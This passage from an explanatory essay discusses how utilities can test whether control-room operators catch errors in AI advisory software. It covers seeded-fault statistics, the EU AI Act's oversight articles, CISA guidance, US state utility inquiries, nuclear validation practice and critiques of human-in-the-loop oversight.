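If the true catch rate were 90%, the chance of catching every fault would be 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29. Catching all 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least 90%. This calculation is one-sided because it sets only a lower limit on the rate. The two-sided interval used above would start at 88% for the same result.

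Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because even good operators occasionally miss a fault. The company can allow a few misses if it plants more faults.

| Misses allowed | Faults needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 95% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% | 88% |

With 29 faults, an arrangement that really catches 95% of faults would fail the test about three times in four. The company has to choose the number of faults and allowed misses before it starts. If it keeps testing until it gets 29 catches in a row, even a poor arrangement will pass eventually.

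The arithmetic also assumes that the results are independent. Five operators who each face six faults provide 30 results, but one operator may miss the same kind of fault every time. If m is the number of faults per operator and ρ the correlation between one operator's results, the test is worth only as many independent results as the total divided by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With six faults per operator and a correlation of 0.2, 30 results count as only 30 / 2 = 15 independent ones. Fifteen catches without a miss would show only that the true catch rate is at least about 82%. Adding operators therefore helps more than giving the same ones more faults. The results also apply only to the kinds of fault tested, so a test with 29 worn bearings would not show whether operators catch frozen sensors.

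The test should count cases of wrong advice separately. The engineer could have the software blame a worn bearing when the vibration is normal, or recommend a procedure that doesn't suit the state of the plant. The test must also include correct advice, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error. If half the advice is wrong, a test with 29 wrong cases needs 58 in total. At 15 minutes each, they take 14.5 hours, or about three hours for each of five operators. But operators would soon learn to expect errors. At a more realistic error rate of 10%, the test needs 290 cases and takes 72.5 hours. A company can compromise by using a low error rate and spreading the cases over a year of training sessions.

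People find faults less reliably when faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A simulator session with many faults therefore probably overstates how well operators detect faults on an ordinary night.

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. Software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and notifies the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was not real. A control room could plant early warnings in the same way, perhaps one a week at each desk, including some between three and six in the morning. An operator might respond by shutting down a healthy pump, or miss a real fault while checking an invented one. A supervisor should therefore know about each planted warning, reveal it before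 anyone touches the equipment, and cancel the test as soon as the plant becomes busy. Planted faults should never enter the signals that drive automatic controls or protective systems.

Before the test, the company should write down which results would make it delay or withdraw the software. It should also promise operators that it will use the results to judge the oversight arrangement and plan training, not to punish individuals. Otherwise operators may warn one another when a test is under way.

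### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight for some of this software. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI systems intended as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list doesn't include oil pipelines, and railway equipment comes under separate EU product law.

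The Act's introductory text defines a safety component of critical infrastructure as one that directly protects people, property or the infrastructure itself, but that the infrastructure can run without. It lists systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes software meant only for cyber security. A model that warns of dangerous pressure in a water main would therefore probably be high-risk, while one that only helps schedule bearing replacements might not be. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, but a supplier that claims the exemption must document its reasons. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) advises power generators with European operations or customers to work out whether their systems qualify.

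Article 14 covers the design of the system. The supplier must build it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If the system may present a risk, the company must suspend its use and notify the supplier. It has to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system at their workplace. A utility that develops its own model for its control room has the supplier's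 duties as well as the user's.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act largely exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

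The two articles cover most of what an operator needs. The experiments on automation bias suggest that making people aware of it does little by itself. Neither article requires a company to test how often operators catch the system's errors, or to give them a minimum amount of time for each decision, though "support" could include that time. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with a training certificate and a stop button. A seeded test would be much better evidence that its people can oversee the system effectively, which is the purpose of Article 14.

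### Guidance and reporting elsewhere

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC covers more of the daily work but is voluntary. It treats alarm errors as a safety risk because they distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. In its generator example, erroneous alarms must be rare, and each alarm must come with context and lead to an action. To counter skill loss, it recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses.

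The agencies distinguish software that advises from software that controls. Advice can go through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. Where AI changes the control logic, the company should build in points at which a person has to intervene, for example when a second sensor disagrees. The agencies also want the AI's actions logged under its own identity, separate from any person's, so that after an accident investigators could tell whether the operator or the software had closed a valve.

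A buyer can use the same guidance when negotiating a contract. It recommends that operators be able to switch AI features off, and that suppliers disclose any sign that their software can give improper advice. It also recommends that companies consider whether a simpler, established method would do the job. The agencies admit that current techniques for explaining a model's decisions may not be adequate for industrial control, and that most international AI standards were written for office systems. Their guidance sets no numerical targets for detection or false alarms, so each company has to set its own.

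American grid regulation deals with AI mostly through older rules. Mondaq notes that AI connected to operational technology must comply with NERC's cyber-security standards on network boundaries, system security and configuration changes. Companies may find it difficult to meet the standard on configuration changes if a supplier updates its model often. The standards protect the system from intruders and uncontrolled changes, but they don't cover whether an operator can recognise a wrong recommendation.

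As of August 2026, according to Mondaq, no state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona had opened a formal inquiry. In September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI every six months, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The vote was on 17 September, so the first deadline should fall in mid-November. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reports that the audit covers gas, water and electric utilities. Utility Dive reports that the order asks for "a complete inventory" of AI uses. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what rules it needs, but an inventory will not show whether operators can oversee the AI they use.

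On 13 October 2026, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to review AI in electric, gas and water systems. According to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*, they want utilities to report every AI system, its purpose, the level of human oversight and the rules for using it. The review would include AI used to operate and maintain the grid, power plants and water treatment. The petition is only a request, and utilities could describe their "level of human oversight" in one line. The authority would learn more if it asked how many AI recommendations each operator handles per shift, how many they reject, and how well they catch errors planted to test them.

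Nuclear regulation has the best template for such a test. Under NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing control-room design, a new design should pass an integrated system validation. Trained crews work through normal operations and emergencies in a realistic simulator, and reviewers judge the crew and equipment together against criteria set beforehand. The guide was not written for learned models, whose errors may change with every update, so a company using the method for them would have to repeat part of the test after each update. In 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI that discusses human factors and offers principles but sets no new requirements.

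### Whether the operator is there to take the blame

All of these rules assume that a person in the loop makes the system safer. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that the person may mainly protect the technology and its owners from blame. She called this a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

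One of Elish's cases is the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979, a relief valve there stuck open and cooling water escaped. A panel light showed that the valve had been sent the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it was closed. Other readings misled them into thinking the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Early accounts blamed the operators. The presidential commission that investigated agreed that they had made a small failure much worse, but it also blamed their training, the procedures and the design of the control room.

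Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used in government decisions, and found that they assign tasks people mostly can't perform, such as recognising when the algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies may then do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier to justify using a faulty algorithm. Green wants an agency to show that the software is suitable and that the proposed oversight works before it uses either.

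His evidence comes mainly from areas such as courts and welfare offices, where decision-makers may never learn whether they were right. An operator can often check a pump within minutes, so she has a better chance of catching an error. But the objection applies fully when she lacks authority, time, information or tested competence.

An operator has authority if she can reject the advice or switch off the software without asking a manager, and if nobody holds a reasonable mistake against her. If the log shows that operators have not rejected a single recommendation in a year, either the software was always right or they did not feel free to disagree.

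A company can calculate whether an operator has enough time to check the software's recommendations. Suppose she has to approve 200 in a shift and has two hours to do it, which leaves 36 seconds for each. If a proper check takes two minutes, she can do only 60, and she will approve the other 140 without one. The company can reduce the number of recommendations, add staff, or have her check only the riskiest 60. If it chooses the last option, it should admit that the software decides the rest.

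Information means evidence from outside the software, such as a second sensor or the original outage request. The operators at Three Mile Island had authority and some time, but an indicator light misled them about the valve's position. Tested competence means that operators like the one on duty, working similar shifts, have caught planted errors at a rate the company set in advance.

If any of these is missing and the company can't supply it, the company should assess the software as if nobody were checking it. A recommendation too dangerous to carry out automatically is still too dangerous after a 36-second approval. In that case, the company needs to get a better model, add an independent automatic check or return to the old method.

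Even with good oversight, people will look for someone to blame after an accident. The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC makes humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, including the people who buy, install and test the software. The agencies advise companies to define everyone's role beforehand, partly to avoid confusion over liability. Legal liability may also extend beyond the operators at the control desk. Mondaq lists possible claims against a supplier for a defective algorithm and against a power generator for inadequate oversight, testing or validation.

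Operators and their unions have a strong interest in seeing the test results. If a company knew that its operators caught only 60% of planted errors and put the software into service anyway, it can hardly blame one operator for the next missed error.
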